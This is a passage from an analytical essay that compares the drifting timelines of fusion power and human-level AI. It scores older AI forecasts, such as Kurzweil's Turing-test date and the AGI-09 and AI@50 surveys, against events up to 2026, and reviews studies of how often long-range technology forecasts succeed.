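Researchers had good surprises too. The Soviet tokamak results of 1968 were much better than most had expected. In 1982 German researchers accidentally found conditions that confined plasma far better than before, and in 1986 the Princeton team unexpectedly doubled its confinement time after cleaning the reactor unusually well. If good and bad surprises had balanced, the date would not have drifted. The long drift suggests that forecasters allowed too little for problems they could not yet identify.

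Some of those problems now seem smaller. Melanie Windridge told the IAEA that physicists have a good understanding of plasmas and that better computers, lasers and superconducting magnets are speeding up progress. This could explain why forecast dates have moved little in recent years, but so could private investment. Companies had raised $6.2 billion by 2023, most of it within a few years. The two explanations are connected, because one company raised $1.8 billion in 2021 after successfully testing a new magnet.

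### Changing the goal

A date can also move later because people raise the standard a machine has to meet. The Turing test has become harder since 1950, when Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 a machine would fool 30% of judges in five minutes of conversation. The AGI-09 organisers suggested an hour, partly because chatbots had improved, and each judge in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet has two hours.

The definitions in surveys also became stricter, moving from most professions in 2012 to every task in 2016, though the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 question leaves out physical work. But people were using strict definitions before machines improved. In 1960, Simon was already predicting machines that could do any human work, and few later definitions are more demanding.

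The best way to test whether changing definitions move the date is to keep the wording of the survey question the same. When Grace's team did this, the predicted dates moved earlier between 2016 and 2023. Stricter definitions may therefore have hidden some of the growth in optimism among AI researchers.

Many early dates in fusion were for something much less than a power station. In 1967 a congressional committee expected scientists to show within 10 or 11 years that fusion was feasible, and in 1971 the expected date was 1980. Anyone who remembers these as promises of electricity will overestimate how far the date has moved.

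But the easier goal slipped too. The National Ignition Facility achieved scientific energy gain only in 2022, more than forty years after those dates, and no tokamak has done so yet. Official goals for the first power plant have also become less demanding. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration wanted its demonstration reactor to produce power at a competitive cost. The 1980 law dropped that requirement, and the plan published in 2021 was for a pilot plant. If the goal had stayed the same, the recent dates might be later.

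The goal of building a commercial fusion plant can move even if the definition of "commercial" stays the same. In 1994 a panel convened by the American electricity industry's research institute decided that fusion would have to cost less over a plant's lifetime than the proven technologies available when fusion reached the market. The panel described the social, regulatory and energy issues as "moving targets", according to Issues in Science and Technology. A fusion design can stop being competitive if other sources of electricity become cheaper during its development.

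### Matching causes to observations

Several of these causes can operate at once. A forecaster can be short of money, too optimistic and unsure of the physics. The table lists the observations that best distinguish the causes.

| Observation | Favours | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| US fusion dates slipped while Congress provided 29% of the aggressive path's budget | Unmet conditions | |
| The Princeton tokamak missed its goal although Congress paid for it | Unexpected obstacles | Money as the only cause |
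| AI dates moved earlier as computing and investment grew | Conditions that came true | A horizon that never changes |
| Congress gave fusion extra money after officials offered a near date | Incentives | |
| Age and predicted wait for AI have a correlation of −0.017 | | Maes-Garreau law |
| Two wordings of one AI question gave 45 and 122 years | Ignorance | Forecasts based on a worked-out path |
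| The National Ignition Facility took about twice as long to build as expected | Planning fallacy | |
| Fusion's date for energy gain slipped by over forty years | Unexpected obstacles, unmet conditions | Changing goals as the main cause |

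## Scoring the mid-2000s forecasts against events up to 2026

By late 2026, AI could do some intellectual work that no person had managed. In November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala had used as an example of a problem where mathematicians seldom try to predict when a solution will come. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question from the late 1970s about which algebraic calculations computers can do efficiently. AI agents also often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

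AI can still fall short at ordinary professional work. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that it had given six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

Whether a forecast from the mid-2000s has come true therefore often depends on whether it was about one ability or all of them.

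### Forecasts that are not yet due

Each forecast can receive one of four verdicts:

- met: the event happened by the forecast date
- failed: the date passed without the event, or the event came before the earliest date the forecaster allowed
- open: neither has happened yet
- unscorable: people who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether the event has happened

A simple count of errors is misleading when some of the forecast dates haven't passed. In 2026, a forecast for 2035 may already have proved too pessimistic, because the technology may have arrived, but it can't yet have proved too optimistic. Scoring distant forecasts early will therefore make them seem biased towards pessimism.

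Median dates should be scored differently from deadlines. If a group's medians are well calibrated, about half of the events should happen before their dates and half after. One miss is therefore only weak evidence that the group is poorly calibrated, but a long run of misses in the same direction is strong evidence.

### Turing tests in 2025 and 2026

Several forecasts depend on the Turing test, which Alan Turing described in 1950 as a party game. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man pretends to be the woman. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that his prediction about five-minute conversations in 2000 was separate and did not set the standard for passing.

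For decades no machine came close to passing as human in conversation. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, ran from 1991 to 2019 and never awarded its silver medal, which required a chatbot to convince half the judges that it was human.

In March 2025, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first passes in controlled three-way tests, from two experiments, one with students and one with paid online participants. Each interrogator had five minutes to question a person and a machine on a split screen. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), analysed 1,023 of these games and added a third experiment with 15-minute games.

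OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did best. Interrogators picked it as the human in 73% of its games, more often than they picked the real person. But it had instructions to play a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. Without those instructions, its rate fell to 36%. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so.

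Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, asked a later model, ChatGPT 5.2, to write its own instructions for a test in Finnish. They expected it to fail, because it would have been trained on much less Finnish than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. But in 36 games, only 17 of the final verdicts were right, while 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Sixteen judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, 23 times in all, and were right only twice.

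This result is weaker than it looks. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions each, so the extra time did not make the test much more searching. The researchers also told the model how long the human's answer was, which may have helped it. Their rule passes a machine unless judges beat chance by a statistically significant margin, which makes a small experiment easier to pass. With 36 games, the results do not rule out the possibility that judges are right nearly two thirds of the time.

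Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, reached the opposite conclusion. They set no time limit, and 36 of 37 interrogators identified the machine. They suggested that short time limits could explain the earlier passes, but they found no significant link between game length and whether the interrogator was right. They also tested GPT-4-Turbo, an older model chosen partly for its price, and told it to write formally. The model and instructions seem a likelier explanation for the difference.

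| Experiment | Model | Length of game | Games | Judges who took the machine for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, playing a character | Up to 5 minutes | 254 | 73% |
| Same | LLaMa-3.1, playing a character | Up to 5 minutes | 247 | 56% |
| Same | GPT-4.5, basic instructions | Up to 5 minutes | 141 | 36% |
| Same | ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | Up to 5 minutes | 133 | 23% |
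| Same | GPT-5, playing a character | 15 minutes | 150 | 59% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2, own instructions | 30 to 100 minutes | 36 | 44% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 14 minutes on average | 37 | 3% |

Temtsin and colleagues also ran the version with a man and a woman, which Turing proposed as the benchmark. Interrogators were wrong in 21 of 37 games, or 57%. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both fooled people at least that often when playing a character. The comparison is rough, because the two teams recruited different people and the 57% comes from a small sample, but it is the closest available to Turing's standard.

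None of this shows that the models think like people. Only 12% of Jones and Bergen's games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and not knowing something was one of the better clues that the other party was a person.

### Kurzweil's date

Kurzweil predicted in his 2005 book that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. If a five-minute conversation counts, they did so in March 2025, more than four years early. By that standard, his 2006 forecast that they would succeed within 25 years has also come true.

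Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is still open because it requires two-hour interviews. He has resisted easier standards. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he kept to his forecast of 2029 and doubted that 15 minutes would be enough. The longer test that GPT-5 later passed lasted 15 minutes.

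Under *A Wager on the Turing Test*, anyone who wants a session before the final one in 2029 has to pay for it. A committee of three chooses the judges and sets the detailed procedure. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third.

Even a computer that imitated people perfectly could lose. Suppose the judges cannot tell the computer from the three people, and each names one of the four at random as the machine. The computer then has an 84% chance of convincing at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four, and the computer must do at least as well as two of the three people. If the rankings are random too, it has only a 56% chance of doing so. If the committee required it to pass all three trials, its chance would be less than one in five.

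An imitator that people choose over a human 73% of the time, for example, would do better than a perfect one. In about October 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the probability that an AI would pass under the terms of Kurzweil's bet at 85%, on a question titled *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020).

### The four milestones from AGI-09

The AGI-09 participants' median date for passing the Turing test was 2040, 15 years after machines first passed a short version. A curve fitted to their median answers gives about a 19% chance of a pass by March 2025. The early pass is therefore mildly surprising but doesn't refute their forecast, though it does suggest that this group of enthusiasts was too cautious.

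That verdict applies to a short test. The forecast is still open for the hour-long conversation that the organisers had suggested, because none of the experiments above included an hour of continuous, skilled questioning. Jones and Bergen thought that tests of an hour or more might be harder for the models.

The second milestone was solving problems as well as a third-grader. AI had met it for written school problems by about 2023. But an eight-year-old also solves problems such as finding a lost shoe or getting a stuck lid off a jar. If those count, the milestone will not be met until robots can handle them reliably. The participants did not say which kind of problem they meant.

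Nobel-quality science looks harder than school arithmetic, but AI may have achieved it within three years of the arithmetic. Although there is no Nobel prize in mathematics, proving the Riemann hypothesis surely qualifies if the phrase describes the quality of the work. On a stricter reading, which requires a discovery in physics, chemistry or medicine that AI makes largely by itself, the forecast could still be open. *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a Slashdot post by destinyland, reports that seven of the 21 participants expected this milestone within 20 years, or by 2029. On the looser reading, those seven were right and the other 14 were too pessimistic.

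The last milestone, surpassing the human level altogether, is unresolved. AI Impacts reports that the participants agreed it would not come before the other three. That seems sensible if "superhuman" means better than people at everything, but less clearly so if the word can describe a machine that outdoes every mathematician but does not meet an employer's standard for research reports.

One participant also predicted that within 30 years computers would be able to do virtually all the intellectual work of trained people "for pennies an hour". This is closer to the usual idea of human-level AI than any of the four milestones, and it isn't due until 2039.

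### "More than 50 years" and "never"

Only six of the 123 votes at AI@50 have a definite verdict. They were for machines simulating every aspect of human intelligence within ten years, and they failed in July 2016. The other 117 are open:

- The three votes for 11 to 25 years will fail if the date passes in July 2031 without success.
- The 14 votes for 26 to 50 years have until July 2056. They would also fail if success came before the middle of 2031.
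- The 50 votes for "more than 50 years" cannot come true before July 2056, but an earlier success would prove them wrong.
- The 50 votes for "never" can be wrong but can never be shown to be right.

Events since 2006 have made the last two answers harder to defend without disproving either. The vote required success in "every other aspect" of intelligence, so conversation alone doesn't settle the question, and one persistent gap is enough to keep it open. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 comparisons between people and AI in six tasks, including captioning pictures, estimating colours and predicting where a person would look. They found that the gap was narrowing.

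Anyone who voted "never" because they believed machines cannot be conscious has not been proved wrong so far. Neither a mathematical proof nor a convincing conversation from a machine would change their mind, so that version of the forecast cannot be scored.

### The other forecasts

Bainbridge's 2085 forecast, the contributors' median, is still open. It will be hard to score because it is for when people will have the computing power and knowledge to build a machine equal to the brain, not for when they will build one. Computers have already reached Moravec's estimate of the power needed, but people can disagree about whether the knowledge exists until someone builds the machine. If someone builds it in 2035, the forecast will have been at least fifty years too late.

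The table gives a verdict on each main forecast as of December 2026.

| Forecast | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: Turing test by the end of 2029 | Met early for short tests; open under the bet | Length of the conversation |
| AGI-09: Turing test, median 2040 | Met early for short tests; open for an hour | Length of the conversation |
| AGI-09: third-grade problems | Met for written problems | Whether practical problems count |
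| AGI-09: Nobel-quality science | Met in mathematics | Whether mathematics counts |
| AGI-09: superhuman AI | Open | Whether AI must be better at everything |
| AI@50: within 10 years | Failed in 2016 | |
| AI@50: more than 50 years | Open until 2056 | What "every other aspect" includes |
| AI@50: never | Open, or unscorable | Whether intelligence requires consciousness |
| Klein: AI surpasses human intelligence, median about 2050 | Open | Whether AI must surpass people at everything |
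| Bainbridge: means to build a machine equal to the brain, 2085 | Open | How anyone could tell that the knowledge exists |
| Moravec: human-sized robots with lizard-like minds by 2010 | Failed | |
| Moravec: robot with a person's intellectual abilities by 2040 | Open | |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence by 2030 | Open | Whether one field is enough |
| Brooks: no mind recognisably like ours before 2030 | Open | What counts as "recognisably like ours" |
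| McCarthy: human-level AI likely by 2056 | Open | |
| Selfridge: no human-level AI by 2056 | Open | |
| Hofstadter: no singularity for a couple of centuries | Open | |
| More: machines very unlikely ever to match human imagination | Open, or unscorable | Whether a new proof shows imagination |

Vinge's and Brooks's forecasts for 2030 could both be right, even though they seem to contradict each other, because a machine might be far more intelligent than people and have a mind nothing like ours.

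All the forecasts that AI has met so far came true before their dates, partly because most of the dates are still in the future. The forecasts that clearly failed were for 2010 and 2016, the earliest dates in the table.

### Bainbridge's other applications

Of the 76 applications on Bainbridge's list (in Bainbridge and Roco), 41 had median dates of 2025 or earlier. Many of these forecasts cannot be scored. For example, one was that new management principles would "vastly increase the effectiveness of administrators" by 2015, and another was that average people would have a vastly improved awareness of the forces operating in their lives by 2020, but there is no agreed way to measure either.

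An application for 2025 shows how to score a more definite one. It says many people will carry a "highly personalized computer database system" that understands their emotions and advises them on their feelings and decisions. Bainbridge was particularly interested in this idea and discussed a personal AI adviser in his own chapter of the book. The forecast has five parts:

1. Many people use it. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using AI chatbots.
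2. They carry it with them. The chatbots run on phones.
3. It is highly personalised. Some chatbots could draw on a user's earlier conversations by 2025, though many people used them without this feature.
4. It advises people on feelings and decisions. Many users asked for exactly this kind of help.
5. It understands emotions. Chatbots can usually identify a feeling from what someone writes and respond suitably. Whether this is understanding is a philosophical question.

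Judged by behaviour, the forecast was met roughly on time, but a reader who requires real understanding cannot score it. The year matters less than it seems, since almost none of the five parts were in place in 2021.

The table applies the same approach to other applications with reasonably clear wording.

| Application | Median date | Position by 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant access to needed information for anyone, anywhere | 2015 | More than half of the world's people were offline in 2015 | Failed |
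| Disabled people use the internet as easily and quickly as others | 2015 | Many websites still work badly with screen readers | Failed |
| Very efficient tools for extracting new information from DNA, proteins and cells | 2020 | Sequencing had become cheap, and AI could predict many protein structures accurately | Met |
| Monitoring of brain activity helps students learn | 2025 | Schools do not generally use it | Failed |
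| Human bodies more resistant to ageing | 2025 | No approved drug has been shown to slow human ageing | Failed |
| Fast brain-machine interfaces transform factory work and control cars | 2030 | Implants let some paralysed people operate computers | Open |
| Affordable sequencing of each person's genome | 2035 | A genome cost about $1,000 by the mid-2010s and less since | Met early |
| Full understanding of how genes affect human performance | 2035 | Far from complete | Open |
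| 3D printers widely used to make finished goods | 2035 | Factories print aircraft and medical parts, and hobbyists print at home | Met early |
| Machines that adapt to a user's style of communication, social context and needs | 2040 | Chatbots do this in text | Met early |
| Complete map of the connections in the human brain | 2050 | Researchers have mapped a fruit fly's brain | Open |

The two rows about genes are a single item in the original, which says sequencing will be technically and economically possible, "so we will fully understand genetic variations in human performance". The first half came true about twenty years early, and the second half may not come true by 2035. Scoring the item as one forecast would leave it open and hide the fact that the contributors were too cautious about the technology and optimistic about what it would explain.

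Whether the 3D printer forecast was met depends on what "widely" means. Printers are common in industry and cheap enough for hobbyists, but most households do not have one. The application does not mention households, so "met early" is the fairer verdict.

The contributors were too pessimistic about machines that process language and about the cost of reading genes, and too optimistic about changing human bodies and using brain signals in everyday life. Chatbots and gene sequencing could improve quickly because developers could test a new version in days or weeks and sell it soon afterwards, while a treatment that slows ageing needs years of trials on people.

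The two failures for 2015 had a different cause. Much of the technology existed, but it had not reached everyone. Whether a forecast containing a word such as "anywhere" comes true depends on money and policy as well as invention.

These examples are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to give an error rate for the whole list. The four items dated 2035 are a better check because they make up a complete group. Printers have arrived, and so has half of the item on genomes. Implanted sensors that detect any illness before the first symptom have not arrived, and neither have devices that largely overcome blindness, deafness and immobility. If the medians were well calibrated, about two of the four should arrive by 2035. The group is already close to that with nine years left, so its dates were perhaps slightly too late on average.

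We can check the order of the list sooner than its dates. The contributors expected bodies that resist ageing 15 years before machines that adapt to how people talk, but the machines came first. AI has also advanced rapidly without the full map of the human brain that they expected to come first, which gives some reason to doubt that order too.

### Hanson's survey

In the early 2010s the economist Robin Hanson tried a different way of estimating when human-level AI would arrive. He informally asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years, as a fraction of the distance to human ability. According to AI Impacts, around half the answers were between 5% and 10%. Excluding work that had already passed human level, all but one were below 10%. Of six experts who commented on whether progress was speeding up, only one thought it was.

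At 10% every 20 years, the whole distance would take 200 years. Most surveys of the time gave median dates between 2035 and 2050, so the choice of method changed the forecast by more than a century.

Asking experts about past progress in their own subfield had an advantage, because they know more about that than about the future of all AI and have less room for wishful thinking. But turning their answers into a date requires assuming that they can judge the distance to human level, even though nobody had reached it, and that progress will continue at the same pace. It also requires assuming that human-level AI will come from the subfields advancing separately, with no method that improves many of them at once.

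The assumption about pace matters most. Suppose a subfield covered 10% of the distance between 1992 and 2012, or half a percentage point a year, and had 90% to go:

| Pace after 2012 | Time to cover the other 90% | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 180 years | 2192 |
| Doubles every 10 years | About 38 years | About 2050 |
| Doubles every 5 years | About 23 years | About 2035 |

The experts could therefore have been right about the past while the extrapolation was wrong by more than a century. Most of them saw no acceleration, so a constant pace looked reasonable in 2012.

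Between 2012 and 2026, a subfield advancing at a constant pace would have covered only another 7% of the distance. Language and mathematics seem to have advanced faster than that. In short conversations, machines rarely fooled anyone at first, but later they were judged human more often than actual people were. AI also solved mathematical problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. One general approach, training large neural networks, produced much of the progress in both fields, contrary to the assumption that subfields advance separately.

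The extrapolation has not failed everywhere. Household robots still struggle with chores that most people find easy, and dexterity has progressed more slowly than language. If human-level AI requires every ability, its arrival date depends on the slowest subfield. But for it to take 200 years, at least one subfield would have to continue at its old pace for most of that time, while AI speeds up research in the others.

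Grace and colleagues included similar questions in their 2016 survey. AI Impacts found at a glance that the answers did not imply waits as long as Hanson's 200 years, though it had not analysed them carefully. His figure may therefore partly reflect which ten experts he asked.

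## Comparing with the record of other long-range forecasts

Several researchers have checked how many old technology forecasts came true. For forecasts made more than ten years ahead, the success rates they found range from 14% to 76%. In the largest set of forecasts made more than twenty years ahead, 36% came true. The researchers chose different forecasts and scored them by different rules, and both choices matter when comparing AI or fusion with this record.

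### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of one hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight people with scientific and industrial experience rate the forecasts. They judged fewer than half good and timely.

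*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts passed. Each judge gave a mark from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that a good prediction had come true and 3 meant "not yet". A forecast passed if its average mark was 2 or lower, which could produce odd results. If five judges gave a forecast 2 and three gave it 3, it failed, although most of them thought it had come true. If four gave it 1 and four gave it 3, it passed, although half of them thought it had not yet come true.

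The judges ranked cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business near the top, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives near the bottom. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication came true, compared with less than half in all other fields. Albright attributes this to forecasters having a trend to follow, since computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967.

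The economist John Kay drew a similar contrast in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He argued that anyone in 1966 who projected the past pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics. Kay also pointed out that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but people did not want them, so a forecast can fail even when the technology is possible.

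Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list of a hundred innovations. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the innovations to arrive, which would make them hugely overconfident. Kahn and Wiener also published a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds that work out to between 17% and 83%. If the first hundred were more likely than those, each must have had a chance above 83%. A forecaster who gave each of the hundred a 45% chance would have been well calibrated.

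### Dates within 30 per cent

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter test. They counted a forecast as right only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was right if the event came between 1997 and 2003. They scored about 300 forecasts and found that those with shorter horizons did better.

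*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that the forecasts Fye and colleagues assessed had success rates of 38% to 39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. Fye and colleagues had removed forecasts more than twenty years ahead as outliers, so the 14% does not directly measure the accuracy of thirty-year forecasts. The same research group later checked a larger set of 1,055 forecasts and again found short-range ones more accurate, according to *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (New Space Economy, 2026).

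Open Philanthropy then paid a member of the group to study long-range forecasts. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) applied the 30% rule to 435 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Of the 260 forecasts with horizons of more than twenty years, 94 (36%) succeeded. The success rate was 33% for horizons of 11 to 20 years and 34% for horizons of exactly ten years. Across all these horizons, 37% of technology forecasts and 18% of economic forecasts succeeded.

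Forecasts for thirty years ahead did as well as those for ten, partly because the rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one. Someone who said in 2005 that human-level AI was thirty years away would count as right if it arrived at any time from 2026 to 2044.

Measured success rates also depend heavily on the choice of documents. Forecasts in a 1964 study by the research institute RAND succeeded 16% of the time, while those in NASA's *Outlook for Space* succeeded 68% of the time. This range is wide enough to explain why Mullins found a much higher success rate than Fye and colleagues for horizons of 11 to 20 years.

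Nearly all of Mullins's forecasts from expert opinion came from the RAND study, and only 10 of 61 succeeded, compared with 48% of forecasts based on numerical trends. This is discouraging for AI surveys, most of which also rely on expert opinion. However, the trend forecasts were often about easier subjects, such as the growth of cities, so the method may not fully explain the higher success rate.

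Mullins concluded that every method did better than random guessing, which would succeed 21% of the time, but the statistics do not support this. The test was only for methods that were clearly worse than guessing, and finding none does not show that all were better. Expert opinion scored 17% in this test, slightly below random guessing.

Both studies also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, but researchers can calculate this error only for events that have happened. In Mullins's main analysis, 187 of the 423 forecasts had no recorded date for the event. Many of these events may never happen, and most of those that do will come later than forecast. Forecasts of fusion power would be among those left out, so the finding does not necessarily contradict the joke about fusion.

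Experts may also know that a technology is coming without knowing which version will succeed. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and numerical methods were best at predicting when. Alexey Sukharev, who worked with Niyazov, Maibakh and others on a 2026 evaluation of Japanese expert surveys about transport, told HSE, a university in Moscow, that medium-term predictions may often be wrong because it is hard to pick the commercial winner among similar technologies. Battery cars, for example, beat hydrogen ones. A forecast of fusion power leaves the design open, but the official American plans of the 1970s depended heavily on one design, the tokamak.

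### Military technology for 2020

The most favourable result comes from Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from works, including a novel, published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world. A technology counted as existing if someone was selling it or using it experimentally, or had built and tested a complete system.

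The scientists could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. Other ways of counting give different figures:

- 59 of the 81 forecasts (73%) scored more than half marks.
- 66 (81%) scored at least half marks.
- 72 (89%) named a direction in which research had advanced and was still active.

By the last measure, a forecast of fusion power could count as correct without any power station existing.

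Forecasts about information, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and other physical equipment averaged 0.65. Albright found the same pattern. The list contains opposing forecasts, one that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms and another that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft. Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that arrived but that no one in their sample had predicted.

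| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | Up to 33 years | Average mark of 2 or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, about 300 in all | 11 to 20 years | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | 260 on several subjects | More than 20 years | Within 30% of the horizon | 36% |
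| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology | 20 to 29 years | Available by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

### How the rules change the score

Whether the AGI-09 survey's Turing test forecast succeeded depends on the scoring rule. The survey's median date for passing the test was 2040, and machines passed a short version in 2025. Kott and Perconti would count that as a success because the technology was available by the forecast date, but it would fail the 30% rule, which required a pass between about 2031 and 2049.

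The American fusion plan of 1990 set 2025 as the date for a demonstration plant. Under the rule, it would have until mid-2035 to succeed, because the date was 35 years ahead. Kott and Perconti's rule would already count it as a failure or give it partial credit.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasts were about world politics rather than technology, but they are unusual in giving probabilities. The score was the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

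Experts had an average error of 0.034 on nuclear weapons, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters, but they had no advantage on borders. Tetlock and colleagues then rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, which they considered moderately plausible, and the experts' advantage on nuclear weapons grew. The advantage disappeared when the forecasts were instead rescored as if there had been a nuclear war. Only 15 of the forecasters counted as nuclear experts, so even the original difference is uncertain.

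Vague forecasts are harder to score than near misses. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. The same problem made many of Bainbridge's forecasts impossible to score.

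Researchers usually leave out forecasts they cannot check, and this can change the result more than any scoring rule. Mullins found 761 forecasts specific enough to assess but could verify only 435, of which 152 succeeded. Depending on how the other 326 turned out, the success rate for the whole set could be anywhere from 20% to 63%.

Muehlhauser concluded that it is hard to learn much from past long-range forecasts. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and had little reason to be careful because nobody planned to check their forecasts. The forecasts also usually lack a simple baseline for comparison, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. He did not find the random guesses in Mullins's study a convincing baseline.

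People who score their own forecasts tend to report better results. Hinesight, a blog by the futurist Andy Hines, reports that he and his colleagues were right about 67% of the time and says that Kurzweil claimed 78%. Hines called Albright's findings "a little cold water". The forecasts were different, so the gap between these results and Albright's does not measure bias, though an outside panel has less reason to score generously.

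### Distant events that arrived

In 1989 David Levy asked participants at the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. It happened in 1997. MIRI gives the answers:

- 13 people named a year from 1992 to 1995.
- One named 1997.
- 28 named a year from 1998 to 2056, and 11 of them chose 2010 or later.
- One said "never".

Only eight years before a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, two thirds of these specialists were too pessimistic about when it would happen. Simon had made the opposite mistake in 1957, when he predicted it would happen within ten years. Forecasters who simply extended the trend in computer chess came very close to the right year.

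Chess suited this method unusually well. Programs had improved steadily for two decades, and players have numerical ratings, so forecasters could see how far the programs still had to go. Human-level AI has no such agreed scale. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete comes closer than anything available in 1989, but it mainly covers software tasks.

A correct date for one milestone can also mislead people about when the next will arrive. I. J. Good wrote in 1976 that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machine ultraintelligence. Programs reached that strength long before AI could do most other intellectual work.

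Mathematicians have misjudged even the order in which problems would be solved. According to MIRI, David Hilbert told an audience in the early 1920s that probably all of them would see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem. He said none would live to see a proof that √2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The transcendence proof came first, within a few years. Fermat's last theorem took until 1994, when the Riemann hypothesis was still open.

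Electric rocket propulsion is the closest match to fusion. People also joked that it was always thirty years away, but it did arrive. Turchi compares today's fusion start-ups with the early days of aviation, when balloons flew first but aeroplanes with heavy piston engines eventually prevailed. If fusion follows that pattern, the leading design so far may not be the one that succeeds.

### Choosing what to compare with

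These examples show that experts can call something distant shortly before it arrives, but not how often that happens, because they include only things that did arrive. A sceptic could just as easily list forecasts that failed, such as those of human hibernation, undersea colonies and mining with nuclear explosives.

The choice of which technologies to study strongly affects the answer. Suppose that 70 years ago forecasters correctly gave each of 100 technologies an even chance of arriving within 30 years, with the same chance every year. About 80 would have arrived by now. Someone who studied only those 80 would conclude that every technology eventually arrives, while someone who studied only the other 20 would conclude that none do. Yet the forecasters' odds were correct for all 100, and about four of the remaining 20 should arrive in the next ten years.

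Researchers can avoid this by choosing the reference class before they know the outcomes and then following every member of it. Kahn and Wiener's list allows this because they fixed it in 1967. A similar test of the thirty-year joke would need a list of all the technologies people were joking about in, say, 1980, including those they stopped joking about once the technology arrived.

Even when a list of questions is fixed in advance, the share that turn out to be yes depends on which questions were chosen. Tetlock and colleagues asked 42 questions about whether a particular country or group would become a declared nuclear power, and within 25 years the answer was yes for five, or 12%. They deliberately left out places such as Iceland and Fiji. If they had asked about all of the world's roughly 200 countries in both years, the same five changes would have made the rate about 1%.

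Fusion fits best with the physical technologies, whose forecasts did worse than those for information technologies in both Albright's study and Kott and Perconti's. AI is harder to place. It runs on computers, and about 80% of the 1967 forecasts about computers and communication came true. But many of those forecasts extended something that already existed, while human-level AI required abilities that no machine had. Most dates for it came from expert opinion, as did the forecasts in the RAND study, which had a success rate of 16%. Albright's judges were more lenient about timing than the 30% rule, which accounts for some of the gap between the two success rates, but neither study is enough to settle which group AI belongs to.
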